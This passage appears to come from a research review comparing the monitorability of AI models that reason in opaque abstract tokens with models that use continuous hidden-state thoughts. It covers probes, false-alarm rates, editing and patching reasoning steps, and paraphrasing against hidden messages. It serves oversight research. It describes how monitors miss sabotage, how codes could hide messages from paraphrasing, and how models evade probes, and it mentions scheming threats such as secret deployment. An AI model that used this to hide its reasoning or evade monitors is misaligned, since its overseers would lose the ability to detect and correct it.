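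A probe on the hidden states at the end of the reasoning beat GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full text. A probe applied before the monitored model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. In a harder version of this early test, which also included cases where the monitored model later rejected the hint, the probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano had only a prompt. Ferreira and colleagues also fine-tuned their text reader, and in math it matched the probe. A stronger or better trained reader might close some of the gap in Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests.

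The probe's position made a large difference. In one model, Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the option named in the hint with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but did little better than guessing in the middle. In Ramjee's model, the signal was strongest at the first thought. An overseer who checks only one position could easily miss the behaviour.

Reading the reasoning still helps a lot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the answers of open reasoning models would miss 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning admits that a misleading hint influenced the answer. For two of the models, it would miss over 90%. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so detecting those would take something like a probe. When the reasoning is opaque, nobody can read its admissions, so probes also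 have to find the cases that only the reasoning would have revealed.

### What a monitor of opaque tokens could use

A monitor can use both the abstract tokens and the hidden states behind them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that their tokens could offer a new way to monitor reasoning, but they don't report any monitoring experiments, so what follows is a proposal.

Nobody has to understand the tokens to label them. An overseer could run a model with and without a hint, as Ferreira and colleagues did, and mark each trace according to whether the answer changed. The simplest classifier would then count tokens:

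$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{a} w_a n_a$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times token $a$ appears in the trace, $w_a$ is a weight learned from the labelled traces and $b$ is a constant. There are only 64 weights, one for each token, so about a thousand labelled traces might be enough to learn them. If AE tended to appear when the model relied on a hint, its weight would be positive.

Counting tokens ignores their order, but order matters. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. A classifier could look at pairs of neighbouring tokens, but there are 4,096 possible pairs, many of which would rarely occur in a small training set. A language model fine-tuned on whole traces would probably do better.

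Ferreira and colleagues' results give some reason to think this could work. The logit lens turned CODI's thoughts into noisy lists of symbols, numbers and word fragments, and a fine-tuned reader still used them to raise its math score from 0.81 to 0.89. But those lists, unlike abstract tokens, contained numbers from the calculations.

Discrete tokens let an auditor state a suspicion precisely and test it. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) makes this argument about a video model. If two clips receive the same code, a statistical test can refute the implied claim that they are similar, whereas comparing continuous vectors requires additional methods. An auditor could likewise test whether AE is more common in hint-driven runs, using only the logs and the labels, without access to the model's weights.

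The hidden states should usually be more informative than the tokens in practice, because they contain the results of the model's own processing, which a small classifier couldn't work out from symbols like "C AE F". In principle they add nothing new, since an overseer can recompute them from a token log. Mirtaheri and Belkin's methods for text need only hidden states and labels, so they should also work on abstract tokens.

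With pause tokens, a monitor can only use the hidden states. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, and trained probes on its hidden states at filler tokens. From the fifteenth of the model's 94 layers onwards, the probes predicted the correct answer better when the filler was a list of animals, which helped the model a lot, than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little. They suggest that monitoring hidden states could reveal computation that monitoring tokens would miss, but they did not test whether probes could detect misbehaviour.

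### An alarm without a reason

Suppose a classifier gives a trace of abstract tokens a score of 0.97 for sabotage. An investigator can identify which tokens raised the score, but knowing that the token "AE" appeared nine times doesn't explain what the model was planning. A probe on a continuous thought has the same drawback. It can identify a direction in the hidden state, but the investigator has to trust that the direction still represents what it did in training.

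A monitor that reads text can quote evidence for its judgement. One version of the monitoring prompt in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) requires a quotation from the response or the reasoning, along with the type of misbehaviour and a severity rating. The quotation may be misleading, since written reasoning isn't always faithful, but a person can look it up and disagree with the monitor.

Even good monitors raise many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the perfect score of 1. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

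Suppose a company checks a million runs a day, one in 10,000 involves sabotage, and a probe performs this well on whole runs. At the 2% setting, it would catch about 57 of the 100 bad runs and raise about 20,000 false alarms. A second monitor or a person could quickly dismiss many of these if the reasoning were readable, but with opaque reasoning they would have to judge from the model's actions, which may look innocent until it's too late to stop the sabotage.

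Readable text also allows a probe to use a different model from the one that wrote the text. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini produced the runs, and the probe used hidden states from GLM-4.7-Flash reading the transcripts. An auditor without access to a company's model could do the same. This wouldn't work with abstract tokens, because the second model would never have learned what they do, and models generally can't interpret each other's continuous thoughts.

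### Behaviours that nobody labelled

An overseer with labelled cases of hint use can train a monitor to detect it, but that training gives no reason to expect the monitor to flag a model that is copying its own weights to another server. Someone reading a chain of thought for one kind of misbehaviour, however, may notice another. METR's investigators could search the Hugging Face transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, since the idea appeared there in words.

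A probe can be worse at detecting even a familiar behaviour in a new setting, as the losses on new common-sense questions show. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found something similar with deception. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which threats they face and train a probe for each, which is sensible for known threats but doesn't help with unanticipated ones.

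The best evidence against this pessimism comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering 28 families of falsehoods, most of which contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

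The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of these tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. More training data generally helped. The probes also worked where a reader couldn't tell from the text whether a model was lying. In one test, two models denied having a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into only one of them. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

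So a probe can detect a behaviour it wasn't trained on if that behaviour involves a kind of falsehood the probe has learned to recognise. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't claim to detect true but misleading statements, or harmful plans that involve no false statement. On longer tasks, the general question caused too many false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. An overseer who didn't suspect a side task wouldn't know to ask about one.

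Someone could try this on a model with opaque reasoning, because the inserted question and answer are ordinary text and the probe uses only the hidden states for that text. It might work equally well after abstract tokens and after continuous thoughts. But those hidden states would need to retain information from the reasoning, and only 5.5% of the training transcripts contained any reasoning.

Any of these monitors could also stop working if training rewards a model for avoiding them. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to evade probes, and they don't know whether hint use would still be detectable in continuous thoughts after reinforcement learning. With abstract tokens, even training that doesn't involve the monitor could change what the tokens do, so an overseer would need to retest the classifier after every update.

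### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to monitor the same behaviour in both opaque tokens and continuous thoughts. Ferreira and colleagues tested continuous thoughts but not opaque tokens, and so did Ramjee. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* puts both kinds in one table but compares their accuracy, not how easy they are to monitor.

Its method does include a decoder that a monitor might use to translate the model's discrete codes into text. During reinforcement learning, a second model tries to solve the problem from the decoded text, and the first model earns a reward if the second one succeeds. This should keep the codes translatable into useful working steps. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the translation reveals a hint or a hidden plan, so a model could earn the full reward with a translation that gives a clean solution but has little to do with how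 the model reached its answer.

Adding abstract tokens to Ferreira and colleagues' experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train the same Llama model to reason in them, teach it to rely on hints as much as the other versions do, and test four monitors. The first would use only the question and the answer, the second would also use the tokens, the third would use the hidden states during the reasoning, and the fourth would use the hidden states at the answer. The first is essential because it shows how much can be inferred from the question's difficulty.

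If adding the tokens improved on the first monitor, that would be the first direct evidence that an unreadable trace is useful for oversight. If only the hidden states helped, abstract tokens would offer little more for monitoring than continuous thoughts. A version with the same number of pause tokens would show whether the choice of tokens affects the probes.

The experiment should also include a second behaviour that none of the monitors was trained on, such as following a secret instruction to give a wrong answer. It would need harder problems too, because the model may not use its opaque reasoning on easy ones.

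## Intervention: editing, removing and replacing reasoning steps

A monitor may trace an alarm to one abstract token or one continuous thought, but that doesn't show whether the step affected what the model did. An overseer can find out by changing the step, letting the model continue and comparing the results. Changing a step can also correct the model's reasoning, for example by fixing a wrong number before it reaches the answer. An overseer can test whether a step matters by erasing it, but to correct it they must also know what to put in its place.

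### The available changes

| Change | To tokens | To hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | delete a token or cut the trace short | skip the step, or set every number in the vector to zero |
| Disturb | shuffle the tokens or insert random ones | add random noise |
| Replace | swap in tokens from another run | patch in a vector from another run |
| Redraw | sample again from the same point | usually impossible, because nothing was sampled |
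| Steer | forbid certain tokens during decoding | shift the vector along a chosen direction |

Steering a hidden state $h$ usually means adding another vector to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ might be a direction that a probe has linked to a behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

After an overseer edits, removes or replaces tokens, the result is still a sequence of known symbols. If F replaces AE, the first layer receives F's usual embedding, and a log can record the edit exactly. Banning an abstract token is also easy, because the software already restricts the model to a short list of symbols and the overseer can just remove AE from it. An edited hidden state, however, may be a vector that the model never produces in normal use. If the answer then changes, the model may have lost information it needed, or the unfamiliar vector may have disrupted the computation that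 followed.

### How models recover from edited text

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, but with readable text an overseer can often tell whether the model ignored the edit or repaired it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) show this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, where they edited the reasoning of nine open models. They used 600 math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, made one of seven edits and let the model continue eight times.

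Some edits were harmless, such as a paraphrase or a correct step from another model. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. In most cases, the models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models generally recovered better, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

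The models often mentioned the problem in their reasoning. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Normally about 15% of sentences in the reasoning expressed doubt. The share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after an edit also helped the models recover. When the edit was the start of unrelated reasoning, placed early in a logic problem, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points on average.

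In John's case, the sentences after an altered 1200 may show that the model caught the mistake. A model that reasons in abstract tokens or continuous thoughts might correct the same mistake in a later step, but the overseer would see only the unchanged answer.

Another model can also take over readable reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered in 65.3% of cases when it continued its own edited chains, while the much larger QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% when it took over those chains. An overseer could therefore give suspicious, unfinished reasoning to a trusted model, as long as that model can follow it.

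### Shuffled and shortened abstract traces

Ramji and colleagues made two kinds of edit to their abstract traces and compared them with similar edits to English reasoning. Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 by 7.8 points, while shuffling the steps of the English reasoning lowered it by 11.0 points. The two shuffles aren't quite equivalent, because the English steps stayed intact and only their order changed.

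Before reinforcement learning, shuffling the abstract tokens lowered the score by only 4.2 points. The drop also grew after reinforcement learning on the other two tests, from 3.7 to 6.0 points on general instructions and from 5.3 to 8.7 on questions that combine facts. The model evidently came to depend more on token order as training continued.

Cutting the abstract trace to 32 tokens lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 84.6%. The same limit lowered the score with English reasoning from 92.6% to 80.8%, which makes sense because 32 tokens of English cover little of the solution to a competition problem. In both cases the model could still write working steps in its answer, so the scores may understate the effect of cutting the reasoning.

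A more informative edit would replace the whole trace with one of the same length from a different problem. If accuracy did not drop, the tokens would mainly be giving the model extra positions at which to compute. If the answer moved towards that of the other problem, the tokens would have to carry information specific to that problem. Ramji and colleagues don't report this test, though it would be simple to run.

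### Do continuous thoughts matter?

Researchers who have run that test on continuous thoughts disagree about the result. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders with little influence on the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the thoughts in Coconut and CODI are compressed reasoning steps that people can steer. Two other studies reach conclusions between these two.

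| Study | Models | Change to the thoughts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | four with 7 to 8 billion parameters | swapped between questions | 8% to 23% of general-knowledge answers changed |
| *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* | GPT-2, Llama (1 billion), Qwen (4 billion) | set one of six to zero | 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers changed in several models, mostly under 10% of common-sense answers |
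| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama (1 billion) | removed all six | arithmetic accuracy fell by 16 to 28 points, logic accuracy hardly moved |
| Chang and colleagues | three with 3 to 8 billion parameters | removed all six | 10.7% of answers changed |
| Chang and colleagues | the same | swapped between problems | 2.5% of answers changed |
| Chang and colleagues | the same | steered an early one | 21.5% or 24.1% of answers changed, depending on the method |

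Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Continuous thoughts mattered most in arithmetic and little on the logic problems. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to use continuous thoughts on a set of logic puzzles, but tested the effect of swapping those thoughts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models weren't trained to use continuous thoughts for such questions, so it isn't surprising that other thoughts worked just as well.

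Zhang and colleagues also swapped written reasoning between questions, and accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points. In two of the four models it fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. But the swapped reasoning probably names an option, and a model might simply copy it. The drop shows that the models follow written text even when it belongs to another question, but not that written reasoning normally contributes more to the answer.

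They also tried steering hidden states in a direction that a probe had linked to a cheerful personality. Editing the positions of the written reasoning raised one Llama model's share of cheerful answers from 26% to 100%, while editing the continuous thoughts raised it only from 3% to 3.75%. However, there were only five continuous thoughts to edit, and written reasoning usually has many more positions. In their tests with harmful requests, editing continuous thoughts also had less effect than editing text.

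### Needing a position and using its contents

Removing a thought takes away both its contents and a position where the model can compute. Aswal and colleagues included a version with pause tokens, which carry no results, and this makes it possible to separate the two effects. With the one-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the pause tokens cut arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, so the model must have depended on the extra positions themselves.

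Removal can also fail in the opposite direction. The GPT-2 version of Coconut with shuffled training stages scored 30.8% with its thoughts and 39.1% without them. The shuffling had kept it practising written solutions, so it may have written out its working when the thoughts were removed.

Patching is a better test of the contents. Aswal and colleagues took pairs of problems with different answers, ran the model on one, and inserted hidden states from its run on the other. They then measured how far the output moved towards that of the other problem:

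$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

$D$ measures how much the output probabilities differ from those in the run that supplied the hidden states. A recovery of 1 means the patch reproduced that run's output completely, and 0 means it had no effect.

In GPT-2, patching all six thoughts had a strong effect on arithmetic with both Coconut and CODI, but no effect on the logic problems. In Llama, patching affected arithmetic with CODI but had almost no effect with Coconut, even though removing Coconut's thoughts had cut accuracy by 21 points. Llama with Coconut seems to depend on having the six positions but to make little use of the problem-specific information in them.

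The larger models may be similar. In tests by Chang and colleagues, replacing a model's thoughts with those from a different problem changed only 2.5% of answers, fewer than the 10.7% changed by removing the thoughts. Making the same swap with written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues still argue that the thoughts transfer a plan, because borrowed thoughts favoured the other problem's answer more often than borrowed text did (48.3% against 30.0%). This is weak evidence because the borrowed thoughts changed so few answers. The results fit better with what Zhang and colleagues found.

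Continuous thoughts therefore carry results in some small models that do arithmetic, but nobody has shown this convincingly for models with several billion parameters. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also found that answers changed less often in stronger models. Those models may be able to do school math without the continuous thoughts, so harder problems would be a fairer test.

A thought can also influence an answer without being necessary for it. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each thought that the answer was most sensitive to. On the logic problems, removing these directions made no difference, but amplifying them changed more answers than amplifying random directions did, at least for Coconut and the pause-token version. So an overseer who finds that a model doesn't need a thought on ordinary problems can't assume that the thought will never affect the model's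 behaviour.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* changed one reasoning step and measured the effect on each later one. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step. In continuous thoughts, it often affected later steps without passing through the ones in between, and in Coconut an early thought often affected the last one directly. Correcting the third thought might therefore not remove an error from the sixth, because the error could have reached it without passing through the third.

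### Vectors that never occur naturally

All these results depend on how the model handles an edited vector. A real thought is never all zeros, so when a model fails after a thought is set to zero, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar input. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* acknowledges this problem and checks its results by comparing six ways of overwriting a thought in CODI, including zeros, average thoughts and several kinds of noise. The same steps tended to matter whichever way the thought was overwritten, but noisier edits generally changed fewer answers. Overwriting thoughts is therefore better for ranking steps by importance than for measuring how much each one matters.

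Large interventions are especially hard to interpret. On arithmetic problems, removing the sensitive directions that Aswal and colleagues had identified hurt the performance of every model they tested, while removing random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the sensitive directions matter. But when they amplified directions by up to 100 times, random ones changed about as many answers as sensitive ones. Strong enough amplification apparently disrupts the computation whatever the direction. In the pause-token version of Llama, amplification had little effect on logic problems until it reached 100 times, when many answers changed. Aswal and colleagues suggest that the model had entered a state it would never reach by itself.

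Patching in a vector from a real run avoids some of this, although the vector may still be unnatural when paired with a different question. Chang and colleagues keep their edits small and preserve the vector's length. For one method, they also pull the edited vector towards the region containing the word embeddings. It isn't clear that this makes a thought more natural, since even unedited thoughts lay far from the word embeddings in the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues examined.

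Editing tokens can also create unfamiliar inputs, since a shuffled trace may be a sequence that the model would never write. But the model has processed each individual token many times, and the first round of warm-up for Ramji and colleagues' model even included random sequences of them. Token sequences, unlike continuous thoughts, also have a probability under the model, which an overseer can calculate to choose edits that the model might plausibly have written.

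### Correcting a thought

Chang and colleagues went furthest in using their findings about continuous thoughts to improve a model's answers. They tried five kinds of edit, none of which changed the model's weights. One moved the last thoughts towards the hidden states the model would have had if it had written out its reasoning. They did this with a linear map fitted to 1,000 problems with both continuous and written solutions. Another found the most similar problem in the training data and turned the second thought towards the final thought from that problem.

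A third made a small change to the second thought, $z_2$, in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer:

$$z_2' = z_2 - \eta\,\lVert z_2 \rVert\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on the correct answer, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

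Chang and colleagues tested the five edits on Coconut and CODI with three models and four sets of questions, and accuracy rose in all 120 comparisons. The gains were small, from 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest was on GSM8K, where an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with Coconut improved from 50.4% to 52.2%, or about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. They chose the strength of each edit using this same model, and the accuracies they report for that search are identical to the final ones, so the Qwen model's gains may be slightly inflated. The other models also improved with the same settings.

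The third edit has a more basic problem, because it needs a correct answer as its target, and an overseer who already knows the answer has little use for the method. Chang and colleagues don't explain where the answer would come from when the model faces a new question.

The edits also seem to change many answers for each one they fix. In the earlier test, the same kind of step changed 24.1% of answers. If the edits were equally strong in both experiments, most of the changes must have either replaced one wrong answer with another or turned right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse.

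None of these edits fixes an identified mistake. In John's written reasoning, an overseer can see 3\*400=1300, change it to 1200 and know exactly what was corrected. The nearest equivalent for continuous thoughts is to take a vector that encodes 1200 from another problem and patch it in. Cywinski and colleagues' swaps suggest this could work in a small model on problems with a fixed pattern. On less regular problems, the overseer would first have to find the mistake. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search for verified steps was least successful when the answer was wrong.

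Nobody knows which abstract token to change either. But an overseer could have the model sample several traces for the same problem and keep the most common answer, without knowing what the tokens mean. With continuous thoughts, the overseer would have to add noise to get different attempts, and decide how much to add without degrading the answers.

### Why codes can't be paraphrased

With text, overseers can also check whether a model is hiding a message in its choice of words. A second model paraphrases the reasoning, and the first model continues from the paraphrase. Paraphrasing should destroy any hidden message but keep the legitimate reasoning. If the first model does just as well afterwards, it probably wasn't relying on the exact wording.

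A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit von Recum and colleagues tried, even though they had compared 100 paraphrases with the originals to confirm that the meaning stayed the same. They weren't looking for hidden messages, and they suggest that the change in style caused the drop. The paraphrases sounded more confident, with doubt in only about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same style. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning also became 22% to 62% shorter, so the models may have stopped checking their work.

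The comparison with the other edits isn't quite fair, because a paraphrase rewrote everything up to the interruption while the others changed only one step. Still, an overseer who saw accuracy fall after a paraphrase would need to rule out a change of tone as the cause before suspecting a secret code.

Nobody can paraphrase a trace of abstract tokens, because nobody knows what AE means or whether another token means the same. An overseer therefore can't decide what a paraphrase should preserve and what it should remove. They could look for tokens that can replace each other without changing the answer, but these might not be synonyms. AE and F could both lead to 60 while only AE makes the model pursue a hidden task later. If both tokens made it pursue that task, swapping them would leave the hidden message in place.

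When codes have a decoder, as in Token Assorted, an overseer could turn them into English, have another model reword the English, and encode the result. But each code covers many possible wordings, so the new text might produce the same codes as before. After further training, the decoded English might also stop matching what the codes do.

Adding a little random noise to a continuous thought might be a partial substitute for paraphrasing, since it changes the vector but leaves most of its contents intact. The noise could blur a message stored in fine numerical detail, but a message stored along a strong direction would survive. The answer would look the same in either case, so it wouldn't show whether the message had been removed.

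## Which kind of opacity is worse: the arguments

A developer choosing between opaque tokens and continuous thoughts has no direct comparison to go on and has to rely on arguments. Some come from researchers, mainly Sheffield et al. and Brown-Cohen et al., and others are inferences from how the designs work. Most of them depend more on whether training tied a reasoning step to human language than on whether the step is a token or a vector.

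### A log on top of the hidden states

The simplest argument for tokens is that they give an overseer something extra and take nothing away. It has three premises:

1. A model computes hidden states at the position of an abstract token, just as it does at the position of a continuous thought.
2. An overseer with the weights can recover those states from the token log and probe them.
3. The log is useful in itself, because people can search it and compare runs.

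If all three hold, an overseer who gets abstract tokens instead of continuous thoughts can still use probes and also gains a record. Nobody seems to have made this argument in full. Ramji and colleagues come closest when they call their tokens a "middle ground" that exposes part of the reasoning for analysis.

Information theory supports part of the argument. If $B$ is the behaviour an overseer is looking for, $H$ the hidden states and $Z$ the tokens, then

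$$I(B; H, Z) \ge I(B; H)$$

Having a model's token log as well as its hidden states can't reduce what an overseer could learn about that model. But the developer is choosing between two models, and training may put different information in their hidden states. The states behind abstract tokens may contain less about the behaviour than continuous thoughts would, or a simple probe may be unable to extract what they contain.

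Codes could make hidden states harder to probe. A continuous thought carries results from late layers forward in a single vector, so an overseer knows where to look, but a code can spread a result over several tokens. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either AE or F, which differ when it has a hidden plan and match when it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe on the two embeddings has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, because neither token is informative by itself and a linear probe can't check whether they match.

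The model also has to make that comparison before it can act on the plan, and a probe could detect the result from then on. But the model may not make the comparison until late in the run. Ferreira and colleagues' probes relied mostly on the hidden states at the answer. To test whether abstract tokens cause this problem, researchers could compare a linear probe with a more flexible one at each position. If the flexible probe did much better, the information would be there but in a form that the linear probe misses.

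Longer traces also produce more false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of positions, independently of each other, it will flag about 6% of harmless runs with six continuous thoughts and 72% of harmless runs with 128 abstract tokens. An overseer can reduce these false alarms by combining the scores from all positions or raising the threshold. So the argument mostly holds for overseers who have the weights, although their monitoring may be slightly less accurate in exchange for having the log.

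### Gradients stop at a sampled token

Models usually learn by backpropagation. The software measures the error in the output, then works backward through the computation to find how a small change to each number would have changed that error. The results are called gradients. In a chain of $K$ continuous thoughts, the gradient reaches thought $k$ through all the later ones. Leaving out the paths through attention that skip some thoughts,

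$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_K}\,\frac{\partial z_K}{\partial z_{K-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. Training can therefore adjust every number in a thought to make it more useful to the steps that follow.

Sampling a token interrupts this process. The model picks either AE or F, with nothing in between, so there is no small change to measure and no gradient can pass from the token back to the probabilities that produced it. Reinforcement learning gets around the problem by scoring whole attempts. In its basic form, it changes the weights in the direction

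$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_k \nabla \log \pi(x_k \mid x_{<k})\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $\pi(x_k \mid x_{<k})$ is the probability the model gave token $x_k$ given the tokens before it, and $A$ measures how far the attempt's score is above or below the average for its question. If four attempts at a question score 8, 6, 6 and 4, then $A$ is positive for the first, zero for the next two and negative for the last. Every abstract token in the first attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

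Sheffield and colleagues worry that gradients passing through a reasoning step would change it in ways that people couldn't understand. They are less worried about reinforcement learning because it mostly searches among outputs that a model trained on human material might already produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar risk in text diffusion models. Developers typically train these models one revision at a time and compare each result with real text. If they ran several revisions before comparing, training would also shape the early drafts to help the later ones.

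This is a good reason to prefer ordinary words to continuous thoughts, but a much weaker reason to prefer abstract tokens. Reinforcement learning can only stay close to human language if it starts there, and AE starts from a random embedding. The barrier is also incomplete, because during Ramji and colleagues' warm-up, gradients from the answer still reach the hidden states at the abstract positions through attention. They also mention a variant in which the abstract tokens' embeddings learn only from these gradients. Later text shapes earlier hidden states in ordinary transformers too, but training pulls those models' output towards human language at the same time, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, and nothing does this for abstract tokens.

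Reinforcement learning can also make ordinary text less useful to monitors. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes one such loss to badly specified rewards and lists other possible causes, such as accidentally showing the chain of thought to the system that grades the answer. But some reports find that reasoning becomes easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that this improvement depends strongly on the training data, and that diverse data and instruction-following examples are critical. It came mainly from more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not from models relying more on their written reasoning.

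Gradients don't always pull reasoning away from human meanings either. SIM-CoT uses them to train each continuous thought to reproduce a written step. So the training objective matters at least as much as whether gradients can pass through the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that a rule against backpropagating through reasoning steps would be enough. Continuous reasoning might work well without such backpropagation, they argue, and future training methods might not resemble backpropagation.

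### Which kind companies would adopt first

Sheffield and colleagues suggest that continuous thoughts may become worthwhile at a smaller scale than abstract tokens. If they do, and companies adopt whichever design becomes worthwhile first, continuous thoughts are the more pressing concern, even if abstract tokens would be just as hard to oversee. The paper reports no experiments on this suggestion, but it is plausible because a vector can carry more information than a token and gradients give training much more detailed feedback than a single score does.

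On the other hand, adding abstract tokens takes fairly little compute. Ramji and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and used 600,000 examples for the warm-up, a million episodes of reinforcement learning and at most 32 graphics processors at a time. A large AI company could easily do the same.

Whether the tokens themselves improve accuracy is less clear. Ramji and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model by gradually removing its written reasoning without replacing it. This model had no reinforcement learning, so the fairest comparison is with a model that uses abstract tokens and has had only the warm-up training.

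| Training method | MATH-500 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning removed, nothing in its place | 88.6 | 52.7 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 53.7 |
| Abstract tokens, with reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 58.8 |

The first two rows are almost the same, so the lead in the last row may come mostly from reinforcement learning. To find out, someone would need to apply the same reinforcement learning to the model without opaque tokens. Until then, these results aren't a strong reason for companies to adopt abstract tokens for accuracy. The gains from continuous thoughts have also been small and have come from small models.

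The closest case to real adoption is OpenAI's Astra, which reportedly runs some of its layers more than once. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it used this design. If the reports are right, Astra fits the prediction that hidden-state reasoning will reach major products before abstract tokens do. But Astra still writes a chain of thought, so it is only weak evidence about whether companies will replace that text with continuous thoughts.

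Even if Sheffield and colleagues are right that continuous thoughts will come before abstract tokens, this makes continuous thoughts more urgent, not harder to oversee. Coming first could even be an advantage, because if continuous thoughts are useful in small models, researchers will have time to study them before they appear in dangerous ones. If abstract tokens become useful only at a very large scale, the first models to benefit from them might already be highly capable.

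### Few bits per step, many steps

The 6-bit limit on each abstract token doesn't rule out elaborate scheming, because the model can still build on earlier results over many steps. In the five-object tracking task, a full trace could record 64 successive orderings of the objects, using two tokens for each, and an overseer would see only a string of letters. Tirosh and colleagues' standard two-layer transformer could track far fewer orderings in a single pass.

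The harms that most concern Sheffield and colleagues seem to need this kind of long, step-by-step reasoning. Examples include a model secretly setting up an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company, or behaving well in training so that it can gain power later.

A full trace has room for only 96 characters of plain text, which is very short for a plan, but the whole plan doesn't have to fit in the tokens. The hidden states at earlier positions remain available through attention, so the tokens only need to carry the results that have to get back to the first layer. Developers could also allow longer traces, and Ramji and colleagues suggest varying the length with the difficulty of the problem.

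The small vocabulary does help an overseer in one way. At any step, they could replace the token with each of the 63 alternatives, let the model continue and see whether its behaviour changes. Doing this once for every token in a full trace would take

$$128 \times 63 = 8{,}064$$

runs, which is expensive but possible for one suspicious case. A continuous thought has no comparable list of alternatives. But this test could miss a plan that the model stored in more than one place, and testing every pair of replacements would take about 32 million runs. The limit on bits therefore makes individual steps easier to test, though no easier to understand.

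### What a narrow channel can squeeze out

Sheffield and colleagues tentatively worry about narrow channels because, if a model can pass on only a few tokens, training may reward it for packing as much information as possible into each one. A continuous thought has so much room that training would put little of this pressure on a model.

Abstract tokens don't yet show clear signs of dense packing, since Ramji and colleagues' model used a few of them much more than the rest. If the second most common token appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, each token would carry at most 4.9 bits on average, compared with 6 if all 64 were used equally. The model may not need to pack more information into its tokens because it can keep so much in its hidden states. Harder problems or shorter traces might change this.

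*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that training a model to keep its reasoning only as long as the task requires can also discard information that monitors need. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, some agents considered alerting a human. That thought did not improve their score, so a model trained to be concise might never write it down. A continuous thought has room for such information, though nothing ensures that the model will include it.

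Developers may be able to restore the monitorability that written reasoning loses when it is compressed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* introduces a training method that largely did so. The method also helped text monitors and probes predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks in models whose monitorability had not been reduced. Nobody seems to have tried it on abstract tokens. If it worked on them, the use of dense or abbreviated codes would be a much weaker objection to them.

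### Text that gives false assurance

On one view, text that only looks readable is worse than continuous thoughts. Overseers know they can't read a vector, but they may wrongly believe they understand reasoning written in fluent English, which leads them to drop precautions they would otherwise keep. This is an inference, but it fits Sheffield and colleagues' reluctance to require that models write clean English.

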